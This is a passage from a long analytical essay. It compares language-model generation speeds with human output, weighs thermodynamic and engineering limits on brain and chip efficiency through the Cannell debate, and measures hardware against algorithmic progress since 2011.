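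A Cerebras system completed a programming task in 1,500 milliseconds, and Gwern guessed that all these changes might cut that to about 10 milliseconds. That would be a 150-fold speedup on hardware that was already about 20 times as fast as its rivals. But Gwern did not calculate this figure, and the savings may not multiply, since a model that already reasons in very few words gains little from further compression.

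### Measured speeds in 2026

Erdil's estimate has held up well for ordinary use of GPUs. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports a test in which Kimi K2.6, a model with a trillion weights, generated 981 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware. That was 23 times as fast as on the median cloud service and 6.7 times as fast as on the next-fastest service, which used GPUs. The median service therefore ran at about 43 tokens per second, and the fastest GPU service at about 146.

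Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol writes up to 750 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, according to *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (OpenAI, 2026). That is up to 14 times as fast as the standard service, which implies a standard speed of about 54 tokens per second. Cerebras states that both versions use the same weights and numerical precision, so the whole gain comes from how the hardware runs the model.

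GPUs can also go well beyond 50 when a company is willing to use them less economically. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, reports that OpenAI's later model GPT-6 Astra has a mode that runs up to eight times as fast as its standard one, on standard Nvidia GPUs with better software. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has a mode that is up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. OpenAI also claims that a chip it designed itself responds with up to 3.6 times less delay than Nvidia's best GPU, according to the headline of Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s 700W Jalapeño ASIC outpaces 1,400W Nvidia flagship GPU*.

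A different kind of model can reach similar speeds. In July 2026, the fastest model in Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* was Mercury 2, at 939 tokens per second. Mercury 2 is a diffusion model, which fills in many tokens at once instead of writing them one by one. This different algorithm avoids some of the waiting in Erdil's calculation.

The highest speed comes from a chip with a model wired into it, which is on Gwern's list. Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026) describes Taalas's first chip, which runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B at 16,960 tokens per second. The model has 32 layers, so if that speed is for a single answer, the chip completes a layer in about 1.8 microseconds. This is over 5,000 times as fast as one of the brain's 10-millisecond stages, and within a factor of two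 of Yudkowsky and Soares's estimate.

But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, with 8 billion weights, and the chip can run only that model and slightly adjusted versions of it. The fixed circuits Cannell had in mind could still learn by changing the strengths of their connections. Taalas fixed the strengths too, giving up most of the ability to learn in exchange for speed. SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026) reports that the chipmaker AMD agreed in August to buy the company, so AMD evidently thinks the exchange can be worthwhile.

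### Compared with a person

The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) that people produce only about 10 bits of information per second in activities such as typing, speaking and playing video games. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words per minute, or about ten characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit.

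The same conversion works for language models. At three words per four tokens, a model that writes 100 tokens per second produces 75 words per second, or about 375 bits per second. The table compares the measured speeds of language models with the typist's two words per second.

| Model | Hardware or service | Tokens per second | Multiple of a fast typist's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Median cloud service | about 43 | 16 |
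| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's standard service | about 54 | 20 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Fastest GPU service | about 146 | 55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cerebras | up to 750 | 280 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Cerebras | 981 | 370 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Taalas | 16,960 | 6,400 |

These ratios are for writing, and a model may need more words than a person to solve the same problem. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports measurements of Anthropic's model at its most thorough setting, where it scored highest on the firm's intelligence index. The model wrote 103 tokens per second but took 232 seconds to begin its answer, long enough to produce about 24,000 tokens of reasoning at that speed. A fast typist would need two and a half hours to write that much. However, a person who knew the subject might reach the answer in a few minutes without putting most of the steps into words.

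The model also took an average of 44 minutes per task in the index, compared with a median of 13 minutes for similar models. Erdil had described this trade-off between speed and quality. A system that produces random words can be extremely fast, and a pocket calculator is faster at arithmetic than any language model. The useful comparison is how long a person and a machine take on a task that both can do well. One person who replied to Erdil estimated that language models were 10 to 100 times faster than people by this measure in 2024, on tasks the models could do.

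A machine can also match people's performance while working more slowly. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue, running on a supercomputer, beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Chess programs on home computers were much weaker with the same time per move, but Erdil argued that they could have played as well as a champion if given far more time per move than the champion had. The first machine to equal human experts at a task may therefore be no faster than they are, and become faster only when its hardware or algorithm improves.

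Faster chips also speed up whole tasks less than they speed up token generation. Cerebras reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a set of professional tasks 5.6 times as fast on its hardware as on the standard service, and difficult exam questions 6.9 times as fast, although the hardware can generate tokens up to 14 times as fast. If it generated tokens at 14 times the standard speed throughout, about 12% of the original time on the professional tasks was spent on things other than generating tokens, such as running tools. In that case, even a chip that generated tokens instantly would finish those tasks less than nine times as fast as the standard service.

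### Circuits that imitate the brain

Language models are only loosely based on the brain, so the closest test of Cannell's idea is neuromorphic hardware, some of which runs much faster than living tissue. In BrainScaleS, a system from Heidelberg University, each artificial neuron is a small analogue circuit whose voltage rises and falls like a real cell's. The circuit is much smaller and charges much more quickly, so the same sequence of events takes far less time. The first version ran about 10,000 times as fast as biological neurons, with up to about 200,000 neurons on a wafer. The second runs about 1,000 times as fast and has 512 neurons per chip, but its synapses can learn by more flexible rules.

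Conventional computers lose speed as the simulated network grows. A standard test is a model of the tissue under one square millimetre of cortical surface, with about 80,000 neurons and 300 million synapses. Kauth and colleagues reported in 2023 that they had run it at 20 times real time on a cluster of reconfigurable chips. In 2013, researchers from Japan's RIKEN institute and Germany's Jülich Research Centre simulated 1.73 billion neurons, about 2% of the human total, using all 82,944 processors of the K supercomputer. One second of brain activity took 40 minutes to simulate, which is 2,400 times slower than real time. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has since simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 GPUs, still roughly 100 times slower than real time.

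Communication causes much of the slowdown, because the processors have to pass spikes to one another at every step, and each spike may have thousands of destinations. Simulating a brain faster than real time makes this harder. If 80 billion neurons fire once per second on average, a copy of the brain running 10,000 times as fast, the speed of the first BrainScaleS, would have to deliver 8 × 10^14 spikes per second, each to several thousand synapses.

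## What do energy and heat allow?

A machine that runs brain-like circuits faster needs proportionally more power, and nearly all of it becomes heat. Cannell argues that the brain already does about as much computation per joule as a conventional computer of its size could. Critics have shown that his limit comes from current engineering practice, not the laws of physics. Ordinary chips may still become about 200 times more energy-efficient, and unconventional ones could go further.

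### Why erasing a bit produces heat

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, which leaves the computer with one possible state instead of two. Under the laws of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states of the computer and its surroundings cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain possible states to compensate, which they do by absorbing heat. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), the physicist Jess Riedel describes temperature as the exchange rate, because it sets how much energy it takes to push a given amount of disorder into the surroundings. The minimum energy for erasing one bit is the Landauer limit of kT ln 2, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature.

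Physicists often measure such small energies in electronvolts (eV). One electronvolt is the energy an electron gains from a one-volt battery, or 1.6 × 10^-19 joules, so the limit is about 0.02 eV. The prediction dates from 1961, but nobody measured this heat until 2012. *Wiping data will cost you energy* (Johnston, 2012) describes the experiment. Physicists used a laser to hold a tiny bead in one of two neighbouring traps and tracked the bead as it flipped between them.

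A brain using 20 watts can erase at most about 10^22 bits per second. Riedel expects the true number to be much lower, because most processes in brain tissue, such as keeping cells alive, produce heat without computing anything.

### Cannell's energy budget for the brain

*Brain Efficiency* argues that no practical computer can work at 0.02 eV per bit. Heat jostles the parts of a computer, so a switch held in place by an energy E is in the wrong state with a probability of roughly exp(−E/kT). At 0.02 eV the switch is wrong almost half the time, at 0.1 eV about 2% of the time, and at 1 eV about twice in 10^17 operations. Cannell therefore assumes that a reliable bit needs 1 eV, about 50 times the Landauer limit.

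He then estimates the cost of sending signals. He models a wire or nerve fibre as a row of tiles, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that each tile uses up the energy of one bit to pass the signal on. The brain has about 10^18 nanometres (a million kilometres) of wiring, which carries around 10 bits per second on average:

10^18 nm × 10 bits/s × 10^-19 joules ≈ 1 watt

Synapses also use energy. Cannell treats each synaptic event as a multiplication with a precision of about 8 bits, or 256 levels. A synapse represents a number by how many charged particles cross it, and a count of N particles varies randomly by about √N. Keeping that variation to one part in 256 therefore takes about 256², or 65,000, particles. Cannell uses about 100,000. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication takes 10,000 eV. The brain's 2 × 10^14 synapses are each active about once every two seconds, so they would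 need about 0.16 watts, and Cannell allows for up to 1 watt.

The wiring and synapses together need 1 to 2 watts, and he puts the brain's actual consumption at 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the limit for a conventional computer of its size. A smaller brain would save energy because its wires would be shorter, but it would have less surface through which to lose heat.

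The 8-bit assumption matters a lot. *Brain Efficiency* itself cites measurements that put the average synapse at around 5 bits, or 32 levels, which would take only about 1,000 particles. Cannell replies that the energy needed rises so steeply with precision that a minority of very precise synapses accounts for most of the total energy.

### The power cost of speed

If every operation takes a fixed amount of energy, a machine that does a thousand times as many per second uses a thousand times the power. Cannell applies this to a device with the brain's layout and efficiency. The table adds the cost of its electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

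| Top rate of each part | Power | Heat through a brain-sized surface | Electricity per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 per second (brain) | 10 watts | 1 kilowatt per square metre | $0.001 |
| 1 million per second | 10 kilowatts | 1 megawatt per square metre | $1 |
| 1 billion per second | 10 megawatts | 1 gigawatt per square metre | $1,000 |

At a million operations per second, the heat is similar to that of a modern GPU, and a cooling system can handle it. At a billion operations per second, a device the size of a brain would become hotter than the surface of the sun if it could only radiate its heat away. Engineers would have to spread the device over a much larger volume, and the longer wires would add delay and use more energy.

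Cannell thinks neurons are slow because animals have limited energy. Low voltage alone does not explain their speed, since electronic circuits running at the brain's voltage of about 0.07 volts could still switch millions of times per second. But an animal living on 10 watts could not power a brain that fast.

Running faster requires a large power supply and good cooling, but the device also finishes sooner, so the energy per thought stays the same. In the table, an hour's worth of human thinking takes about a tenth of a cent of electricity at every speed.

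### A large slow memory or a small fast one

Cannell argues that with a fixed power supply, a designer has to choose between the size of a memory and how often the machine can read all of it. Suppose the power is enough to read 10^14 bytes per second. The machine could have a memory of 10^14 bytes and read all of it once per second. It could instead have a memory of 10^5 bytes and read all of it a billion times per second, which would make it extremely fast but leave room for almost no knowledge.

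Cannell thinks the large, slow memory is better for a learner, which has to store its experiences. At 5 bits per synapse, the brain can hold about 10^15 bits, roughly what he estimates a person takes in over a lifetime.

By his estimate, a GPU from 2021 could do the arithmetic for a brain-sized network at the brain's speed, but it had less than a thousandth of the memory needed to hold the network. Holding one such network would take about 1,000 GPUs, which could then run 1,000 copies of it at once.

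Each copy would still use far more energy than a brain, because the weights must move from memory to the arithmetic circuits. Moving 10^15 bits over 3 centimetres takes about 3,000 joules by Cannell's wire formula, and doing so 100 times per second takes 300 kilowatts. In the brain, each weight stays at its synapse and only the neurons' signals travel, and there are about 10,000 times fewer signals than weights.

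### Does a reliable bit have to cost 1 eV?

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), by a commenter called DaemonicSigil, challenges Cannell's energy budget. The first objection is to the figure of 1 eV for erasing a bit. A bit is like a ball in one of two valleys with a hill between them, and a high hill makes the bit reliable. To erase the bit, a machine can lower the hill, nudge the ball into the valley that stands for 0 and raise the hill again. The machine can in principle recover the energy stored in the hill, so only 0.02 eV has to become heat, however high the hill is. Cannell had cited the computer scientist Michael Frank for the higher figure, but DaemonicSigil pointed out that Frank was assuming there that the machine discards all of the energy. Later in the same paper, Frank explains that the machine can recover part of it.

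DaemonicSigil also denied that multiplication requires many charged particles. A digital circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers has to erase at most 16 bits, which takes 0.32 eV at the Landauer limit. Cannell's synapse needs thousands of eV to do the same.

The last objection is that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever launched it could recover the launch energy by slowing it down at the end.

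Cannell answered that he had been discussing conventional, irreversible machines, which lose all of a bit's energy whenever they change it. All commercial computers and brains work this way. He accepted that reversible machines, which recover the energy, could eventually do better, and agreed that he should have written "limits for conventional computation" more consistently. This is a reasonable defence of his numbers, but it makes the claim much weaker, because the limits of conventional machines, unlike the laws of thermodynamics, would not apply to a different kind of computer.

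### Is a wire a row of tiny bits?

The physicist Steven Byrnes disputed Cannell's account even of conventional wires, in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A wire on a chip carries a bit as a high or low voltage. Byrnes considers a wire a tenth of a millimetre long whose voltage rises over 100 trillionths of a second. A signal crosses that wire in less than one trillionth of a second, so the voltage rises along the whole length practically at once. Neighbouring tiles therefore always hold the same bit, and nothing has to copy it from one tile to the next.

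Byrnes explains the real losses by a mismatch in voltage. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, because an electron carries so little charge that a smaller voltage could not hold it back against heat. A signal in a wire needs only about 0.7 millivolts to stand out from the noise. Engineers use the transistor's voltage for both, and since the energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, the wires lose

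(500 / 0.7)² ≈ 500,000

times as much as they need to. Avoiding this loss would require either billions of tiny converters to raise the voltage at each transistor or a new switch that works at about a millivolt. One candidate is a microscopic lever that carries the charge of many electrons and makes contact by physically moving. Byrnes thinks several such devices are sound in principle but doubts that manufacturers will adopt them soon.

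Another commenter, spxtr, tested the supposed limit on a real cable. The example, which *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023) reproduces, is a 100-metre rigid coaxial cable carrying a 1-watt signal at 5 gigahertz. The manufacturer's figures imply that 0.094 watts reach the far end and 0.906 watts turn into heat. The most data a cable can carry per second is B log₂(1 + S/N), where B is the range of frequencies it uses, S is the power received and N is the power of the noise. With 2.5 × 10^-11 watts of thermal noise, this gives

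5 × 10^9 × log₂(1 + 0.094 / (2.5 × 10^-11)) ≈ 1.6 × 10^11 bits per second

The cable therefore loses about 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre. Cannell's lowest figure for a wire was about 10, almost 200 times as much. Cannell replied that equipment using such cables loses 1 to 5 femtojoules, which is still below his bound. The example shows that the bound is not a general law about wires, but coaxial cable is far too thick to use inside a chip, so chip designers may not be able to do as well.

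Cannell replied to Byrnes that he regretted calling the wire energy "fundamental". He still finds it significant that thin nerve fibres and chip wires lose similar amounts of energy per bit per nanometre, although evolution and engineers arrived at them separately. He takes this as a sign of a real trade-off between a wire's size and its energy use. Byrnes has a simpler explanation for the chips, since the usual voltage and the ordinary formula for a wire's losses give about the same number without assuming any tiles.

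### The prize and the "half a million"

In April 2023, two days after DaemonicSigil's post, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced a contest to check Cannell's essay, which led to the exchanges with Byrnes and spxtr. He awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, spxtr and Ege Erdil. He had earlier given a talk presenting Cannell's view, but after the contest he described himself as "much more skeptical" and thought the tile model was probably invalid. He still considered many of the essay's points about design trade-offs sensible. He judged the entries as a layman and rewarded new technical arguments, so the prizes are weak evidence about who was right.

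The dispute had started with Yudkowsky's estimate that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. His reason was that neurons have to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of fibre to be ready for the next spike. Cannell attacked the estimate as wildly wrong in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023).

But the two estimates are compatible if each refers to a different limit. On Cannell's figures, the brain spends 10 watts on 10^14 synaptic events per second, or about 600,000 eV per event. That is about 2 million times DaemonicSigil's minimum of 0.32 eV for an 8-bit multiplication, an even larger gap than Yudkowsky claimed. The brain is five to ten times above Cannell's minimum, which assumes noisy analogue synapses and conventional wires.

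Physicists outside the debate agree that the brain is far from the Landauer limit. Riedel thinks the brain is very unlikely to come anywhere near it, and notes that cells sometimes use billions of molecules to communicate about 5 bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), Wolpert says that ribosomes, which build proteins in cells, come within a factor of about 100 of the limit. He expects neurons to do much worse, because they use very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

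*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025), by contrast, estimates that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the energy of the Landauer limit. That result comes from assuming that the brain performs 6 × 10^18 operations per second and erases 128 bits in each. But Cannell's count of operations is 60,000 times lower, and a synapse stores about 5 bits.

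### How much better can ordinary chips get?

In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency of the kind of transistor circuit used in nearly all current chips. They added up the energy needed to switch the transistors and charge the wires for one operation on 4-bit numbers. They assumed the best possible transistor would use 0.2 to 6 eV per switch, a range that includes Cannell's 1 eV, and that each operation would involve 30 to 3,000 switches. They calculated the energy for the wires with the standard electrical formula, as Byrnes did.

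The central estimate of the limit on energy efficiency is 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than Nvidia's H100. The uncertainty is roughly a factor of five either way, so the remaining gain could plausibly be from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. Cannell had expected less than a tenfold gain from existing designs.

By the same estimate, if an 8-bit multiplication takes four times the energy of a 4-bit one, an ideal conventional chip could do 10^14 of them per second on less than 0.1 watts, which is less than a hundredth of the brain's 10 watts. The real gap would be smaller, because the chip's figure leaves out the energy for moving data over long distances, which the brain's includes.

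Today's chips are far from these limits. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) puts the energy use of the best logic gates at about 100,000 times the Landauer limit. Sharma (2026), in *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*, estimates that Nvidia's newest AI chip, the R200, performs at most 2.5 × 10^13 4-bit operations per joule, which is about 190 times below Ho and colleagues' limit. Sharma finds no clear gain in this measure over the previous generation, because each chip now draws roughly twice the power. The improvement was in moving data, as the R200 reads about 22 terabytes per second from memory, compared with 8 for its predecessor.

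That is a sensible priority because moving data takes much more energy than arithmetic. By Ho and colleagues' figures, multiplying two 16-bit numbers takes about 0.15 picojoules (10^-12 joules), while fetching one from separate memory takes about 80 picojoules, over 500 times as much.

Data movement also limits speed. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) describes the usual test, which divides the operations a chip can do per second by the bytes it can read per second. This ratio is about 2,300 for the R200. If a program does fewer operations than that per byte, the arithmetic circuits have to wait for data. A language model with 4-bit weights does only about four operations per byte when it writes a single answer, because each byte holds two weights and each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition.

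### Reversible, optical and in-memory computing

The obvious remedy is *in-memory computing*, which does the arithmetic where the weights are stored, as synapses do. Ho and colleagues left it out of their limit. Of the unconventional approaches, it is the closest to ordinary use. Cerebras already keeps a model's weights beside its processors, and Taalas builds them into the circuit. Chips that also multiply by adding up electric currents, instead of using digital logic, could save more energy. But *Brain Efficiency* noted in 2022 that the most efficient designs of this type matched Cannell's estimate for a synapse only below 4 bits of precision.

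Light can carry data with very little loss, so it is attractive for connections between chips. It is much less practical inside a chip. Light with an energy of 1 eV has a wavelength of about a micrometre, 1,000 times the size of Cannell's tiles, so optical parts are bulky compared with transistors. In 2023, Byrnes knew of no plan to replace more than 90% of a chip's wiring with light.

Superconducting wires lose no energy to resistance, but they have to be kept cold. DaemonicSigil points out that some work at the temperature of liquid nitrogen, which is fairly easy to maintain. Cooling cannot get total energy use below the Landauer limit, however. A colder chip releases less heat for each bit it erases, but even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the saving.

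Reversible computing could go below the limit by avoiding erasure. A reversible machine keeps enough information to undo each step. At the end it copies the answer and runs the calculation backwards, which clears its working memory without erasing any information. Riedel says this makes a large computation two or three times slower at worst. Wolpert doubts it saves any energy, because the machine must eventually erase its stored information and old input before it can be reused. Riedel replies that the input and output are usually tiny compared with the working memory, which running backwards clears without erasure.

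Riedel's argument seems stronger in principle, but he also explains why chipmakers have had little reason to act on it. A chip that wastes thousands of kT on each operation gains almost nothing by saving the last kT. Better conventional designs can remove most of the waste first.

### How much does electricity matter?

Even an inefficient artificial mind might be cheap to power. A machine that matched a person but used 1,000 times the brain's 20 watts would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs about $2 per hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 uses about $3,000 of electricity in five years, a tenth of its 2023 price of $30,000. Several people made this point to Cannell, and he agreed that energy would not be the main constraint on early human-level machines. He expects energy's share of the cost to grow as hardware becomes cheaper.

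In *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*, Stiefel and Coggan (2023) take the opposite view. They argue that a superintelligence would have to outperform a large population of people, not just one person, and that machines are so much less energy-efficient than brains that they could never get enough energy to do it.

The strength of this argument depends on how many people the machines must match. At 20 kilowatts each, machines equal to a million people would draw 20 gigawatts. That is huge but not impossible, since Sharma puts the average consumption of the world's data centres in 2024 at 47 gigawatts. Machines equal to a billion people would need 20 terawatts, about as much as humanity's entire energy use. If chips reached the efficiency limit that Ho and colleagues estimate, and the whole machine's efficiency improved as much as that of its arithmetic, matching a million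 people would take about 100 megawatts.

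## Since 2011, have chips or algorithms improved faster?

Algorithms have probably improved faster than chips since 2011. By most estimates, better methods each year at least halve the computation needed to train a language model of a given quality, while the computation that a dollar buys grows by only a third to a half. The computation used to train the largest models has grown four- or fivefold a year, mainly because developers have spent much more on chips. Premise 4, that algorithms run out of room for improvement before hardware does, is about the long run, so we can't tell from fifteen years of fast progress whether it is true.

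### Clock speed, cost and spending

Clock speeds have risen only slowly. Intel's Pentium 4 reached 3.8 billion ticks per second in 2004, and the fastest desktop processors ran at about 6 billion twenty years later. AI chips are slower, and their clock speed has grown by about 5% a year, from the roughly 1 billion ticks per second that Cannell assumed for a GPU in 2011 to 1.755 billion for the H100, released in 2022.

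The obstacle is heat. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches grows with the square of the voltage. Until the mid-2000s, engineers lowered the voltage whenever they shrank the transistors, so chips could run faster without overheating. But transistors stop switching reliably as the voltage approaches half a volt, so engineers could not keep lowering it, and raising the clock speed now makes the chip hotter.

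Manufacturers have put more circuits on each chip instead, which raises throughput. The research group Epoch AI reports in *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) that the performance of a single AI chip has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. Prices have risen more slowly. Nvidia's H100 cost six times as much as its P100 from 2016 and did seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Performance per dollar has doubled roughly every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or about 64-fold over the fifteen years since Cannell wrote. Energy efficiency has improved by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

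Those figures describe the chips for sale. Epoch AI also calculated the performance per dollar of the chips customers bought, and found that it rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025. It grew 6% a year until mid-2024 and roughly 100% a year once Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

Total computing power has grown much faster than chip performance per dollar because it also depends on how many chips people buy. In Epoch AI's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose 16-fold after inflation, from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to $60 billion at the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose only 2.5-fold.

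The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, but Epoch AI estimates that it has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using software tools, has grown faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that it grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which can run agents faster than their arithmetic speed alone would suggest.

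| Measure | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock speed of AI chips | 2011–2022 | 1.05× | 14 years |
| Performance per dollar, leading chips | since early 2010s | 1.3× | 2.5 years |
| Performance per watt, leading chips | to 2024 | 1.4× | 2 years |
| Performance per dollar, chips sold | 2023–2025 | 1.5× | 1.7 years |
| Performance per chip | since 2015 | 1.6× | 1.5 years |
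| Computing power sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6× | 5 months |

### How to measure an algorithm's improvement

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by comparing how much computation an old and a new method need for the same result. Suppose a training method from 2020 needs 10^20 FLOP to reach a certain test score, and a method from 2022 reaches the same score with 2.5 × 10^19. The new method has a *compute-equivalent gain* of 4. Over those two years, the required computation halved every 12 months.

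Suppose the developer also uses ten times as much compute in 2022, or 10^21 FLOP. If the gain is 4 at every compute budget, the old method would need 4 × 10^21 FLOP to do as well, which is 40 times the original budget. Researchers call this 4 × 10^21 FLOP the *effective compute*. Because the two improvements multiply, researchers compare their contributions on a logarithmic scale. The better algorithm accounts for log 4 / log 40, or 38%, of the increase, and the larger budget accounts for the other 62%.

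The calculation depends on how well the old method would perform with a modern budget. Developers rarely spend millions of dollars training an obsolete network to find out, so most studies estimate it.

### Older problems in computer science

Classical algorithms are easier to compare, since anyone can run an old program on a new computer. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute surveyed areas including chess and factoring large numbers. She estimated that gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware.

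*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) summarises several later studies. Sherry and Thompson (2021) examined more than 100 families of algorithms and found that, for problems with a million items, between 30 and 43% had improved faster than hardware, while many others had stagnated. The gains were greater for larger problems, as one would expect if they came from moving to a better complexity class.

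In 2020, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider tested programs that decide whether a logical formula can be true. They ran programs from 2019 on a computer from 1999, and programs from the early 2000s on a computer from 2019. The two combinations solved about the same number of problems, so two decades of better algorithms had helped about as much as two decades of better hardware.

Koch and colleagues (2022) compared programs for planning and scheduling from about 2001 and 2020. Hardware improvements made them 20 times as fast. Better algorithms made them another 9 times as fast on problems where every quantity can vary smoothly, and another 50 times as fast on harder problems where some quantities must be whole numbers.

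These results fit only part of Cannell's view. He expected algorithms to stop mattering once they reach the best complexity class, and the many stagnant families may have reached it. But for the logic problems and for planning with whole numbers, the work required by every known method grows exponentially in the worst case. Programmers still made enormous gains by exploiting patterns in the problems people want to solve, so an algorithm can keep improving for decades without moving to a better class.

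### Language models from 2012 to 2023

Ho and colleagues collected 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023 and compared how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and a standard collection of news articles. They began with a *scaling law*, a formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size and its training data:

error = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants. They then assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing N and D, each by a fixed percentage a year. They chose the percentages that best fitted the 231 results.

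Training takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, so the two effects multiply. For example, if better methods doubled the effective size every 24 months and the effective data every 12 months, the computation needed would halve every 8 months, since 1/24 + 1/12 = 1/8. The estimate from the real data was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Ho and colleagues extended the trend to estimate that algorithms improved about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Chip performance per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, so it rose only about 12-fold in that time. But the computation used for training rose about a million-fold, because developers bought many more chips and ran them for longer. Ho and colleagues attributed 60 to 95% of the improvement in the models' predictions to larger models and datasets, and 5 to 40% to algorithms.

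The 22,000-fold figure is uncertain. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold. Computing budgets and methods also improved together, so their effects are hard to separate statistically. The study behind the figure also assumed that every developer has equally good methods at any given date, although some are clearly ahead. Parker Whitfill argued that without this assumption the growth rate might be as much as nine times lower. Anson Ho later called this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

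More recent estimates vary widely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2- to 6-fold a year, and about 5-fold for the computation used in the largest training runs.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for newer models that matched older ones with less computation. The gains ranged from 2- to 400-fold a year with a median of about 10, but the study itself calls this method quite unreliable because there were so few pairs to compare.
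- Ho's best guess in 2026 was also 10-fold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. He included the training that teaches a model to reason after it has learned to predict text, which most studies leave out for lack of data.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. Cheaper hardware and changes in the market account for part of that fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate of 3.22-fold a year for openly available models, which adjusts for cheaper hardware. Developers can reduce the cost of running a model by spending more on training it, so these figures are not directly comparable with the others.

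### Gains that depend on scale

The worked example assumed that a new method has the same gain at every budget. Often it does not. Suppose that the old method's error falls as C^(−1/10) and the new method's as C^(−1/8), where C is the computation used in training, measured in units of some small budget. To match the old method at budget C, the new one needs C^0.8. Its gain is therefore

C / C^0.8 = C^0.2

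which is 10 when C is 100,000 and 100 when C is 10 billion. If budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, as they have for notable AI models, the measured gain rises by 33% a year even if nobody invents anything after the new method.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the progress in language models may have been of this kind. They started with a small modern transformer, the type of network behind current language models, replaced its improved parts with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same error. Most parts changed the computation needed by less than 2-fold. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the transformer from its predecessor, the LSTM, together reduced it 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements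 partly overlap.

They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By contrast, replacing later improvements to the transformer with older versions hardly changed how quickly its error fell as computation increased.

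Another gain came from dividing the computing budget better between model size and training data. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most of any extra computation on larger models. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed that the model and its training data should grow at the same rate. The benefit of this change grows with the budget, from negligible to large.

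Extrapolating to a budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, where the trend for notable models stood in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM:

352 (transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

On a logarithmic scale, the two gains that depend on the amount of training compute make up 88% of the total. With a budget of 10^16 FLOP, which is tiny by current standards, the total gain would be only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from a decade of Moore's law, the trend by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles every two years. Algorithms have therefore improved faster than chips for the developers with the most chips, but perhaps not for someone training a small model.

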